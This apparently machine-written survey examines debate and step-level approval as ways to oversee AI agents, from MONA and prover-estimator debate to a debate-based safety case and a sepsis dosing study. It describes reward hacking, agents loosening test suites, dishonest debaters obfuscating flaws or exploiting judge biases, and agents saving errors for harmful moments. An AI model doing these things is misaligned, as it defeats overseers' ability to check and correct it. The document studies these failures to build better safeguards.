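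In a debate, an action's outcome can enter the verdict in more ways, because the judge relies on what others say. A critic with access to next month's error logs would bring the outcome into its arguments, and a judge model trained on which of the agent's own upgrades later caused incidents would bring outcomes into its verdict. Debaters can still predict consequences and cite what happened after other past upgrades, but they can't use what happened after this one.

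The judge should also ask the debaters whether an action is good, rather than whether it will score well. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast the reward in the loan task. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick. Debaters asked to predict the score could truthfully make the same argument.

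People disagree about how strict the condition should be. In Kokotajlo's sketch, the judge sees none of the action's results. In his reply under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended showing the overseer the state immediately after the action, mostly because this seemed safe and would prevent simple errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. Showing the judge this state gives the agent no incentive to influence anything later, although it appears to conflict with the rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences. In the causal diagram behind the theorem by Farquhar and colleagues, the action affects a state that affects both current rewards, so the agent already has an incentive to influence the immediate result.

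Shah's version gives the agent a reason to make the immediate result look good, for example by having the upgrade print a reassuring message. It also requires someone to carry out the action before the judge can rule on it, which is fine for a click but not for deleting a database. Another commenter suggested letting the overseer undo an action after seeing the result, where that is possible. Neither idea helps with the overflow problem, because right after the upgrade the billing service works and the tests pass.

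### What happens when a model learns to approve

If a learned model gives the approval, its errors become part of the reward. Heath ran a small test of this in the camera grid world, using two simple classifiers trained on examples of situations and actions. One predicted the probability that the agent was on course for the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was on course to hack the reward. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

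None of the learned-approval runs returned to heavy reward hacking. But even in the best run, the agent neither hacked nor did what was intended about 88% of the time, and an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Most configurations ran only once, and all the runs were short. The results are compatible with learned approval being safe but slow to train, and also with hacking appearing later, as in the invented example above.

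The classifiers also had reliable labels, which an approval model for software would lack, because the experimenter in a tiny grid world knows which sequences of moves are hacks. Nobody can label the bad upgrade with that certainty before the quarterly report runs. The labels would have to come from the judge's verdicts, so the approval model would learn the judge's mistakes too.

### Token costs and the size of a step

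Kokotajlo gave figures for a hypothetical training run in a question under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. The agent takes 1 trillion basic actions and produces 10 trillion tokens, or 10 per action. At 10,000 tokens of debate per action, the debates total 10 quadrillion tokens, 1,000 times the number of tokens in the actions themselves.

With the larger steps that Shah suggested, of perhaps 100 such actions each, a step has 1,000 tokens. If its debate still has 10,000, the debates cost only 10 times as many tokens as the actions:

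| | One action per step | 100 actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Number of debates | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Action tokens per step | 10 | 1,000 |
| Debate tokens per step | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Debate tokens in total | 10 quadrillion | 100 trillion |
| Debate tokens per action token | 1,000 | 10 |

Designers might also save compute by leaving out the rebuttals, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gives most of the benefit at test time. But the figures don't include the tokens the judge and debaters read, and asking the judge for eight votes multiplies the compute it uses. Debate can also slow learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model played both sides, so only about half of each training batch improved its solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

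Larger steps use fewer debate tokens because each action gets less scrutiny. With 100 actions in a step, the debaters have an average of 100 tokens, or a few sentences, to discuss each one. A critic can devote the whole debate to one flaw, but it first has to find that flaw among the 100 actions. A rejection is also less informative, because the agent learns that something in the step was bad but not which action.

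Larger steps also weaken MONA's protection. If the coding agent loosens the test suite and submits a careless upgrade in the same step, the judge may reward both with a single verdict. The multi-step hack has become a single-step hack, which the judge has to notice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want steps to be safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable damage, and they note that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents. They also describe a variant that keeps steps small but also counts rewards from the next *M* steps. In the camera grid world, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made reward hacking more common.

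A fixed number of actions per step is probably a poor choice for the coding agent. A hundred commands that only read files could share one debate at little risk, but merging the upgrade should have its own debate, even though it is a single action.

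## Theory: what debate guarantees, and how an argument about one action can hide its flaw

Theorists have worked out which questions a weak judge can settle correctly with the help of strong debaters, and what the debaters must be able to do. When the debate is about an agent's proposed action, the question is always whether the action is good. The answer often depends on events long after the action, so judging even a small action can require a very large argument.

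### From a lone judge to a full debate

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a program *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. *H* takes a question *q* and the debaters' statements, and outputs true or false. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

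| What the judge reads | When the answer is yes | Problems covered | For the library upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | *H*(*q*) | P | The judge works out alone whether the upgrade is safe |
| A proposal *x* | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | The agent offers evidence that the judge can check |
| A proposal and an objection *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | The upgrade survives every possible objection |
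| *n* alternating statements | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, …) | ΣₙP | The agent has an answer to every objection, and so on |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | The same, but longer | PSPACE | The exchange continues until the judge can check the last point |

P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

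The second row corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a judge scores whatever the agent proposes. The third row adds a critic. The bad upgrade fails there because the warning about the quarterly report is an objection that the judge can check and the agent can't answer.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if the debaters play perfectly. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem has a formula like the one in the last row. The theorem also assumes that the judge is never wrong about the final statement. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE, but it gives a reason to hope that a weak judge doesn't have to limit what an agent can learn.

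The earlier example of a novice judging a Go move belongs in the last row of the table, since Go with a limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE. The limit matters because a debate may be too short to settle the question. If the debate allows 100 moves and the losing side can hold out for longer, that side can say that the question is too deep to resolve and prove it by surviving 100 moves.

The debaters have to argue about a forecast because the judge rules on the upgrade before the next quarter happens, whereas in a debate about Go, a player can play the game out.

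### Halving a long forecast

Debate can check a very long forecast if the judge can check each single step of it. Suppose the billing system will add about a million invoices to a running total over the quarter, and the agent claims that the new version will handle them all. The debate could go like this:

1. The agent states the total after the last invoice and after the middle one.
2. The critic says which half contains an error.
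3. The agent states the total at the middle of that half, the critic chooses again, and so on.
4. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge checks that one addition.

For the bad upgrade, the halving ends at the invoice that makes the total too large. The agent claims the total goes up as normal, the critic claims the new version raises an error, and the judge can run that step to check. A forecast twice as long needs only one more exchange. Irving and colleagues use this argument to show that debate can handle a simulation whose length is exponential in the size of the question.

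The argument works only for a *deterministic* simulation, in which each state completely fixes the next. If chance plays a part, a dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible even though the overall result is extremely unlikely. Suppose each of the quarter's 63 working days has a 5% chance of producing a total large enough to crash the report. The report then has only about a 4% chance of running. But the agent can describe a quarter in which no such day occurs, and whichever day the critic picks, the agent's claim about it is 95% likely to be true.

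Irving and colleagues considered two repairs but left the problem open. Fixing all the random events in advance makes the simulation deterministic, but real agents probably couldn't learn to predict it, especially in a chaotic environment. The critic could also present a second plausible future in which the report crashes, but a dishonest critic could do the same to a good upgrade.

### Obfuscated arguments

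Even without chance events, the halving argument requires a critic who knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that critics often lack this knowledge when people debate physics problems. They had already changed the rules to stop evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no fix for it.

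In an obfuscated argument, a few flawed steps make the conclusion invalid, and the argument is too large for a simple search to find them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. That isn't enough reason for the judge to distrust the argument, and the honest debater has no other reason that the judge can understand.

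Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater then splits each assertion in a similar way, using new statements. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and checking one at random finds the false one less than 1% of the time.

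An argument about a single action can easily have this form. Suppose the upgrade affects 100 components, and the agent claims of each that it still works. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

If the debate ends with the judge checking one component at random, good upgrades always pass and bad ones pass about 98.7% of the time. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, the average reward is only 0.013 higher for good upgrades than for bad ones, compared with a gap of 0.5 or 0.6 in the earlier example of error rates.

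The 39% assumes that the faults are independent. If the components could only fail together, because of a single mistaken assumption, the risk would be 0.5%, and if no two faults ever occurred together, it would be 50%.

If the critic can find the overflow problem by searching the code for anything that relies on negative totals, the flaw is not obfuscated. It becomes obfuscated if each component has its own undocumented behavior, because the critic can then say only that an upgrade of this size usually breaks something, without knowing what. That would be just as true of a good upgrade. Irving and colleagues had suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, which would help the judge see that the overall risk is 39%. But a judge who gives every such upgrade a 61% chance of being safe rewards good and bad ones equally.

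### Do smaller steps help?

The company could split the upgrade into 100 actions that each move one component to the new version. If the judge accepted them all without finding anything, the total risk would still be 39%. But each component would get its own debate, and if those debates found half of the faults, the risk would fall to about 22%. The company would have to run 100 debates to achieve this.

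This works well only if each small action has value by itself. If a half-upgraded system is worse than either version, moving the first component is good only if the other 99 will work too. The debate about the first component then has to forecast whether they will, so it covers the same 100 claims as a debate about the whole upgrade. A Go move is an extreme case, since it is the smallest action in the game and its merit still depends on everything that follows.

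Smaller steps also let the agent learn between actions. The judge must not use an action's own results to reward it, but the judge of the next action can see the current state. The agent could first run last year's quarterly reports on a test copy of the new version. That action is easy to argue for because it takes little effort and can't damage the live system. If a report crashes, the critic of the real upgrade can point to the crash, so the debaters don't have to predict it. An early test is therefore more useful than dividing the upgrade into equal pieces, although it can reveal only faults that the test data trigger.

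### Preferring steps that a person can follow

Under the recipe from the MONA comment thread, the rater prefers a series of understandable steps to a correct leap that the rater can't follow. Irving and colleagues give this preference some support, suggesting that answers nobody can explain may be less trustworthy, and that waiting for systems that can explain themselves may do little harm if the delay is acceptable. For an agent, the rule excludes actions whose purpose the judge has to take on trust.

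But the rule doesn't prevent obfuscated arguments. The judge can understand "This component still works" and each of the other 99 claims, and still have no idea whether the conclusion is right. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry about a debate of 100 statements in which a person can understand only three neighbouring statements at a time.

The rule can also make honest arguments longer and more fragile. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident of something but can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check, because their confidence rests on concepts and instincts that come from experience. To convince a layperson, they would have to replace each of these with many small steps. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for physics problems, less than half of the argument took about 30 steps, and the judge often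 needed to be at least 99% sure of a final step to favour the honest side. If the judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps and the conclusion needs them all, confidence in the conclusion is only 74%.

So a better rule would also require that the agent and the critic could find a flaw in the steps if there were one. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes describes two main hopes for solving the problem. One is a protocol that could recognize when this requirement is met, and the other is that obfuscated arguments will be rare in practice. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, because the proof has the same structure as their own understanding. A coding agent may have that kind of understanding of the library's arithmetic, but perhaps not of 100 services that different people wrote over ten years.

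### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to write down every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set two goals:

- The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem.
- The number of human judgements should stay fixed, however long the computation is.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a contract written by a model, where a person would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences. It proves that debate protocols with this property exist for several kinds of problem, including ones with chance events. In the protocol for chance events, described earlier in the discussion of hidden messages, the debaters draw the random numbers jointly, so a dishonest one can't choose the outcomes that suit it. The paper also shows that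 the honest side can win with a polynomial number of simulation steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

The drawback is that the argument has to be short enough to write out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code change, where the coding agent would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For the upgrade, the agent would have to justify each of the 100 components in full. The critic could then read all of it and point to the faulty line.

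That seems reasonable for a change to critical software, but much less so for every action of an agent that takes thousands a day. Barnes and Christiano add that if the debaters can write everything out, the designers could simply have a model trained to imitate a human checker read the whole text. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also drops the opposing debater and studies protocols in which a single prover convinces the judge about computations that draw on human judgement.

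### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep debates short without rewarding obfuscation. In an ordinary debate the critic loses by failing to locate a flaw. Here the critic only has to say how likely a flaw is, and the proponent has to show that these probabilities are wrong. The proponent is called the prover and the critic the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the game as follows:

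1. The prover says whether the main claim is true. Here the claim is "the upgrade is safe". The estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A computer randomly draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim according to those probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would then hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
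5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true, and this answer takes the place of the computer's result.

At level *k*, the prover's payoff is

$$r^k \, s \,(m - p).$$

Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The result *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover's statement *s* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator receives the opposite amount. Since *r* is less than 1 and the levels count down to zero, later rounds carry larger rewards, and the judge's decision counts most. The prover also receives a small initial reward that is larger on average when its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

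Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. An ordinary critic would have to guess the false one and would usually lose. The estimator instead gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover can't reliably exploit such small errors, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

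Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a certain positive amount on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument meets a stability condition. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff low with only moderately more computation. This second result holds even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol may reject good actions but should not teach the agent to argue for bad ones.

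The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find one. It builds the estimator through a series of corrections, and each correction requires true answers that nobody has. An attempt to train language models with this protocol failed, as a later section describes. The guarantee also assumes that the estimator can work out whatever the prover can. A commenter on the blog post asked about a prover who knows where the flaw is when the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that the estimator should see the prover's reasoning or context. The assumption may not hold if an agent reasons in private about the reporting service and its critic can't read that reasoning.

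### What stability demands of an action

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can't make a large difference to the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of differing. A small ρ means a stable argument, and the protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ. The definition of stability in the first version of the paper led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

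Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Even if up to a sixth of all the studies were seriously flawed, there would still be no majority against the drug. In this case ρ is 4. For an upgrade that needs all 100 components to work, ρ is 100. If each component has a 0.5% chance of failing and no two ever fail together, the chance that the upgrade works falls by 50 percentage points.

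This difference determines how much training the method needs. The number of debates before the agent gets a useful signal is on the order of ρ raised to the number of levels. With one level, that is about 4 debates for an argument like the drug one and about 100 for the upgrade. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so it couldn't handle 100 at once. The prover could instead split the components in half repeatedly, over seven levels. But when every part has to work, ρ is 2 at each of those levels, so the agent would need about 2⁷, or 128, debates, which is no saving over one debate per component.

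A stable argument for an action therefore needs several pieces of evidence, none of which is decisive. The company could run the old and new versions side by side for one quarter, compare their results every day, and keep the old version ready to take over. The claim that the upgrade will do no lasting harm could then hold even if any one of these measures failed. This suggests that prover-estimator debate would favour actions that have backups and can be undone, which is a useful bias in an agent.

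The evidence also has to be independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence always allows a stable argument. Their method resembles taking a majority vote. But they say it is unclear how often such evidence exists in practice, or whether a judge could recognize it. For example, fifty passing tests are weak evidence if the same agent wrote them all and never considered a very large total.

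In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to distinguish bad arguments from honest ones that also need every step to be right, and the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. How much this caution hinders an agent depends on how many good actions have only fragile arguments in their favour.

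### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

These guarantees all describe debaters who already play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how debaters could learn to play from the judge's verdicts. At first, the debaters in their model don't know which arguments the judge will accept. In each round they get a new question, the proponent answers yes or no, both sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer, just as the coding agent's reward never reflects what happens to the quarterly report. The paper measures success by the number of wrong answers over all the rounds.

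The first finding is that a critic that aims only to minimize its worst-case losses has no incentive to argue well. Even perfect arguments can't defeat a right answer, so in the worst case the critic loses every round, and every strategy is equally good, including a useless one. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which such a critic keeps giving replies that help the proponent, and the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. When the critic's score counts only the losses it could have avoided, the debaters give at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however many rounds there are. Scoring an agent's critic this way would mean not penalizing it for losing to a good upgrade, but someone would have to know that the upgrade was good.

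In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with the improved payoff, while two debaters who cooperate to find the right answer are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. However, their cooperating debaters already share the goal of being right, and debate is supposed to produce honest behaviour in models that may lack this goal. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly and warned that, without an independent definition of honesty, the two could agree on consistent lies.

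The result about wrong verdicts matters more for step rewards. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, then in some cases any pair of debaters will make on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also describe a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. In standard *online learning*, where a learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes when *k* is large. In debate, the share of wrong answers may therefore stay well above the share of wrong verdicts. These results concern constructed worst cases, so they are weak evidence about how a language model would typically learn. But they are a reason not to assume that a judge who is wrong about 1% of actions will produce an agent that is wrong about 1% of actions.

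### One irreversible action

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each session of perhaps 12 hours. Debate covers the agent's individual actions, with questions such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" Training on the verdicts continues while the agent works.

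The argument rests on four claims:

1. The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting is safe even with that share of errors.

The fourth claim is necessary because the theory limits only how often the agent is wrong. It doesn't identify the wrong actions or show that they are harmless, and an agent with bad intentions could save its errors for when they would do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as the worst possible, and require a setting where serious harm takes many bad actions.

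For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, so one is bad on average. The probability of serious harm is about 0.4% if it requires five bad actions and about 63% if one is enough.

Now suppose the upgrade converts all of the company's invoices to a format that the old version can't read, and deletes the originals. One bad action is enough to do lasting harm, so the fourth claim fails. The third fails as well, because training the agent after the mistake won't bring the invoices back. That leaves only the judge's verdict on this one action, and a low average error rate is little evidence that the verdict is right. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't hold in such settings. They also say that it is not yet strong even where errors are tolerable, partly because nobody knows how to make sure that an agent isn't deliberately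 avoiding certain strategies in training.

They suggest that an agent could generate many candidate actions and apply debate to them before carrying one out, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. For the agent's finished research paper, they propose repeating the debate several times and accepting the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps when judges make random mistakes, but much less when a flaw is obfuscated. If one of the 100 components is faulty and each debate ends with a check of a random component, ten debates will all miss the fault about 90% of the time.

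The company can also change the action by keeping the original invoices until the first quarterly report has run. That way, it can still undo a bad upgrade, and an error by the judge leads to a failed report instead of lost records.

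## An agent trained on debate rewards at every step: the sepsis study

In one published study, *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) trained an agent to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. The agent received a separate debate reward for each action in a sequence, an arrangement that Irving and colleagues had left to future work. The study predates today's language-model agents. Its agent, debaters and judge are small neural networks, and the debaters present hospital measurements instead of sentences.

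The agent learned from the records of 18,585 intensive-care patients and never treated anyone itself. Slightly more than 6% of the patients died. Each record divides the patient's stay into four-hour steps, 13 on average. The state at each step consists of 44 features, such as heart rate, blood pressure and age. An action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible actions.

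### A debate made of measurements

One debater argues for the agent's action. The other argues for the action of a baseline policy, which Sukovic and Radanovic trained on medical rewards alone. The debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see all 44 features of the patient's state.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, without repeats, until six are visible. A random draw decides who starts.
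3. The judge sees the six features and nothing else about the patient. It gives each action a score for how well those features justify it.
4. The debater whose action has the higher score receives 1 and the other receives −1. If the scores are equal, both receive 0.

In an invented example, the agent proposes raising the vasopressor dose and the baseline policy proposes giving more fluid. The agent's debater reveals low blood pressure, and its opponent reveals low urine output, which can mean that the patient needs fluid. The agent's debater then reveals that the patient has already retained several litres. The debaters can't explain why these measurements matter, so the judge has to interpret them using only what it learned in training. It also has no information about which debater revealed each one.

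There are about 7 million ways to choose six features out of 44, so the debaters have a lot of influence over what the judge believes about the patient.

### Combining the verdict with the patient's health

The reward for a step mixes the debate's result with a medical reward:

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r^e + \lambda\, r^d.$$

The environment reward *r*ᵉ is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. At earlier steps it is smaller and depends on organ failure and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. The debate reward *r*ᵈ is five times the payoff of the agent's debater, so it is 5, 0 or −5. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Sukovic and Radanovic trained policies with five values of it.

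| Weight λ | Reward for winning one debate | Reward for the patient's survival | How often the agent chose the baseline's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 36% |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 35% |

Even at the smallest weight, λ = 0.25, an agent that won all 13 debates of an average stay would earn a reward of 16.25 for them (ignoring discounting), more than it would get for keeping the patient alive.

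The agent in this study learned *offline*, from a fixed set of records, rather than by proposing actions and having them debated, as the formula describes. Sukovic and Radanovic explain that the two debated actions came from the dataset. One was the dose the clinician gave, and the other was a random alternative. Because the agent's own proposals were never debated during training, it couldn't try an odd dose, find that the judge favored it, and propose it more often, which is how judge hacking usually develops. The absence of obvious judge hacking in this study therefore isn't much reassurance about an agent that learns by acting.

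### What an opponent adds

To train the judge, Sukovic and Radanovic needed to know which of two actions was better justified. They assumed that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's action to the random alternative. The judge's accuracy is the share of such pairs in which it picks the clinician's action, and it depends heavily on who chooses the features:

| How the six features were chosen | Judge's accuracy |
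|---|---|
| At random | 65% |
| By their influence on a trained policy's decision | about 70% |
| By one debater arguing for the clinician's action | near 90% |
| Half by an agent trained without an opponent, half by an adversary | 38% |
| Half by a debater trained against an opponent, half by an adversary | about 85% |

The jump from 65% to nearly 90% came from a single debater that chose all six features and always argued for the clinician's action, which counted as correct by definition. The result shows that a debater can persuade this judge of the right answer, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a debate. An equally skilled debater might do just as well arguing for the wrong answer.

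The last two rows are more informative because they include a debater arguing for the wrong answer. Sukovic and Radanovic froze each trained debater, then trained a new adversary to persuade the judge to choose the random alternative. Each side revealed three features. The adversary reduced the judge's accuracy to 38%, below the 50% expected from chance, when the frozen debater had trained without an opponent. Accuracy stayed at about 85% when the debater had trained against one.

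Sukovic and Radanovic also ran a version with alternating turns, in which the agent trained alone did even worse. So its poor results probably didn't come from having to reveal its three features before the adversary chose its own. The agent trained on debate seems to have done better because an opponent answered it during training. This is good evidence for including an opposing debater, and it bears on who should defend an agent's action. A coding agent that has only ever explained its upgrades to a judge may learn to offer evidence that sounds fine but doesn't hold up when an opponent replies.

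Two ways of training the debaters worked about equally well. In *self-play*, a debater argued against a frozen copy of itself, which the researchers updated every 100,000 training steps. In *maxmin*, the opponent was a separate network that received 100,000 training steps for every 4,000 of the main debater's, so the main debater always faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The researchers also tried a graded payoff equal to the difference between the judge's two scores. This had little effect without an adversary and slightly lowered accuracy with one.

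In shorter debates, with four features instead of six, the judge's accuracy was about 59% when the features were random, but a debater who chose them could still raise it to almost 90%.

The second row of the table gives the result for SHAP, a common method for measuring how much each input contributed to a model's output. This modest result suggests that the facts that drove a decision are not necessarily the ones that best justify it to a judge. A designer who wants to know why the agent acted would need something other than the evidence the debaters chose.

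### The weight of the debate and the judge who sees everything

As λ increased, the agent disagreed with the baseline policy more often, and the judge increasingly preferred the agent's action when they disagreed. Estimated performance on patient outcomes fell. Sukovic and Radanovic describe this as a trade-off between performance and justifiability, although they found the loss small. In their conference slides, they in effect recommend a moderate λ, noting that it already produces policies the judge highly prefers. The policy trained on debate rewards alone remained competitive.

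They then replaced the debate with a judge that saw all 44 features, and trained a policy on its verdicts for each value of λ. These policies and the debate-trained ones valued the clinician's action at least as highly as the random alternative about equally often, even though the judge in the debates had seen less than 14% of the state. Estimated patient outcomes were also similar, but policies trained with the fully informed judge had an advantage that seemed to grow with λ.

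This is encouraging for cases where the judge can't read everything, because six well-chosen facts contained most of the information the fully informed judge used. But the fully informed judge is not a standard of truth, since it was another network trained on the same assumption that the clinician is always right. The comparison only measures how much the judge lost by seeing a selection of the facts.

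### Whether the doses were any good

The judge's preference for the agent's actions can't answer this question, because the same judge had supplied the rewards. An agent trained on a judge's rewards will usually choose actions that judge prefers, whether or not its decisions have improved. The judge had also been trained to tell a clinician's dose from a random one, but now it had to choose between the doses of two trained policies, and neither dose may have matched the clinician's. Its 85% accuracy on the first task is weak evidence of its accuracy on the second.

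Patient outcomes would be a better test, but nobody gave these doses to patients. Sukovic and Radanovic estimated the outcomes with *weighted importance sampling*, which averages the outcomes of recorded stays and gives more weight to stays in which the clinician acted as the new policy would have:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

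*G*ᵢ is the outcome of stay *i*, 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The weight *w*ᵢ is the product of one ratio for each step of the stay. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that a clinician would.

But these products quickly become tiny. A policy that always picks a single dose assigns a weight of zero to any stay that departs from it. If such a policy had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the clinician at each step, it would match an entire 13-step stay about once in 8,000 stays. The test set had roughly 2,800 patients, of whom perhaps 170 died. Researchers can make the estimate less erratic, for example by capping the weights, but it can still depend on a few patients.

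In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined how far such estimates can be trusted. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records from the same hospital database, also with four-hour steps and 25 actions. The performance of the learned policies changed significantly with the evaluation method and the reward design, and in some cases a random policy scored higher. Because the estimates vary this much, a small measured loss from adding debate rewards is weak evidence that the true loss is small.

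Sukovic and Radanovic also plotted mortality against the gap between the clinician's dose and the policy's recommendation. For every policy, mortality was lowest where the two agreed. This may reflect how sick the patients were rather than the quality of the recommendations, since clinicians may depart from the usual doses mainly for unusually sick patients, who would be more likely to die under any policy.

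The data may also contain an error. Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* reports that Shengpu Tang of Emory University and co-authors found that most work on reinforcement learning for sepsis over the past decade had misaligned the timing of measurements and treatments. This lets future information into the state. In their simulations, the apparent reduction in deaths disappeared once they corrected the timing.

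It is unclear whether the debate study has this error, but it could matter more there than elsewhere. The 44 features include total fluid intake and cumulative fluid balance. If either covers the four hours in which the clinician gave the dose, a debater can practically tell the judge what the clinician did by revealing it. The judge would then pick the right action without assessing the treatment. Luo, Pan and colleagues removed a similar feature, the fluid given in each four-hour window, because it was part of the action.

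### From sepsis to the library upgrade

Assuming that the clinician is always right makes the verdicts easy to score, but it removes the difficulty that debate is meant to address, which is judging an action when no trusted expert has already chosen one. A company deciding whether an upgrade is good faces that difficulty. No human judged any of the debates. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that real judges would disagree with each other, and they warn that debaters could learn to exploit a human judge's biases.

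Using a random alternative makes the task even easier. Whatever the clinician chose, at least 16 of the 24 other actions differ from it by two or more dose levels of at least one drug. Sukovic and Radanovic also trained a judge on pairs of neighbouring doses. This was the hardest version, but the test revealed features at random and had no debaters. An agent's plausible mistake is probably closer to a neighbouring dose than to a random one, as with the bad library upgrade, which is nearly identical to a good one.

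The debaters also couldn't lie. They could leave out an inconvenient measurement, but every value they revealed came from the patient's record. Irving and colleagues consider this essential whenever the judge can't see everything. In their example, debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody can reveal the coin. A critic of the upgrade could show the judge the line in the reporting service that looks for negative totals, but the claim that this line will make the quarterly report crash is an inference, which a debater can get wrong or make up. Sukovic and Radanovic suggest using sentences, paragraphs or references as evidence in debates about text, and say that finding a clear and expressive set of arguments is difficult.

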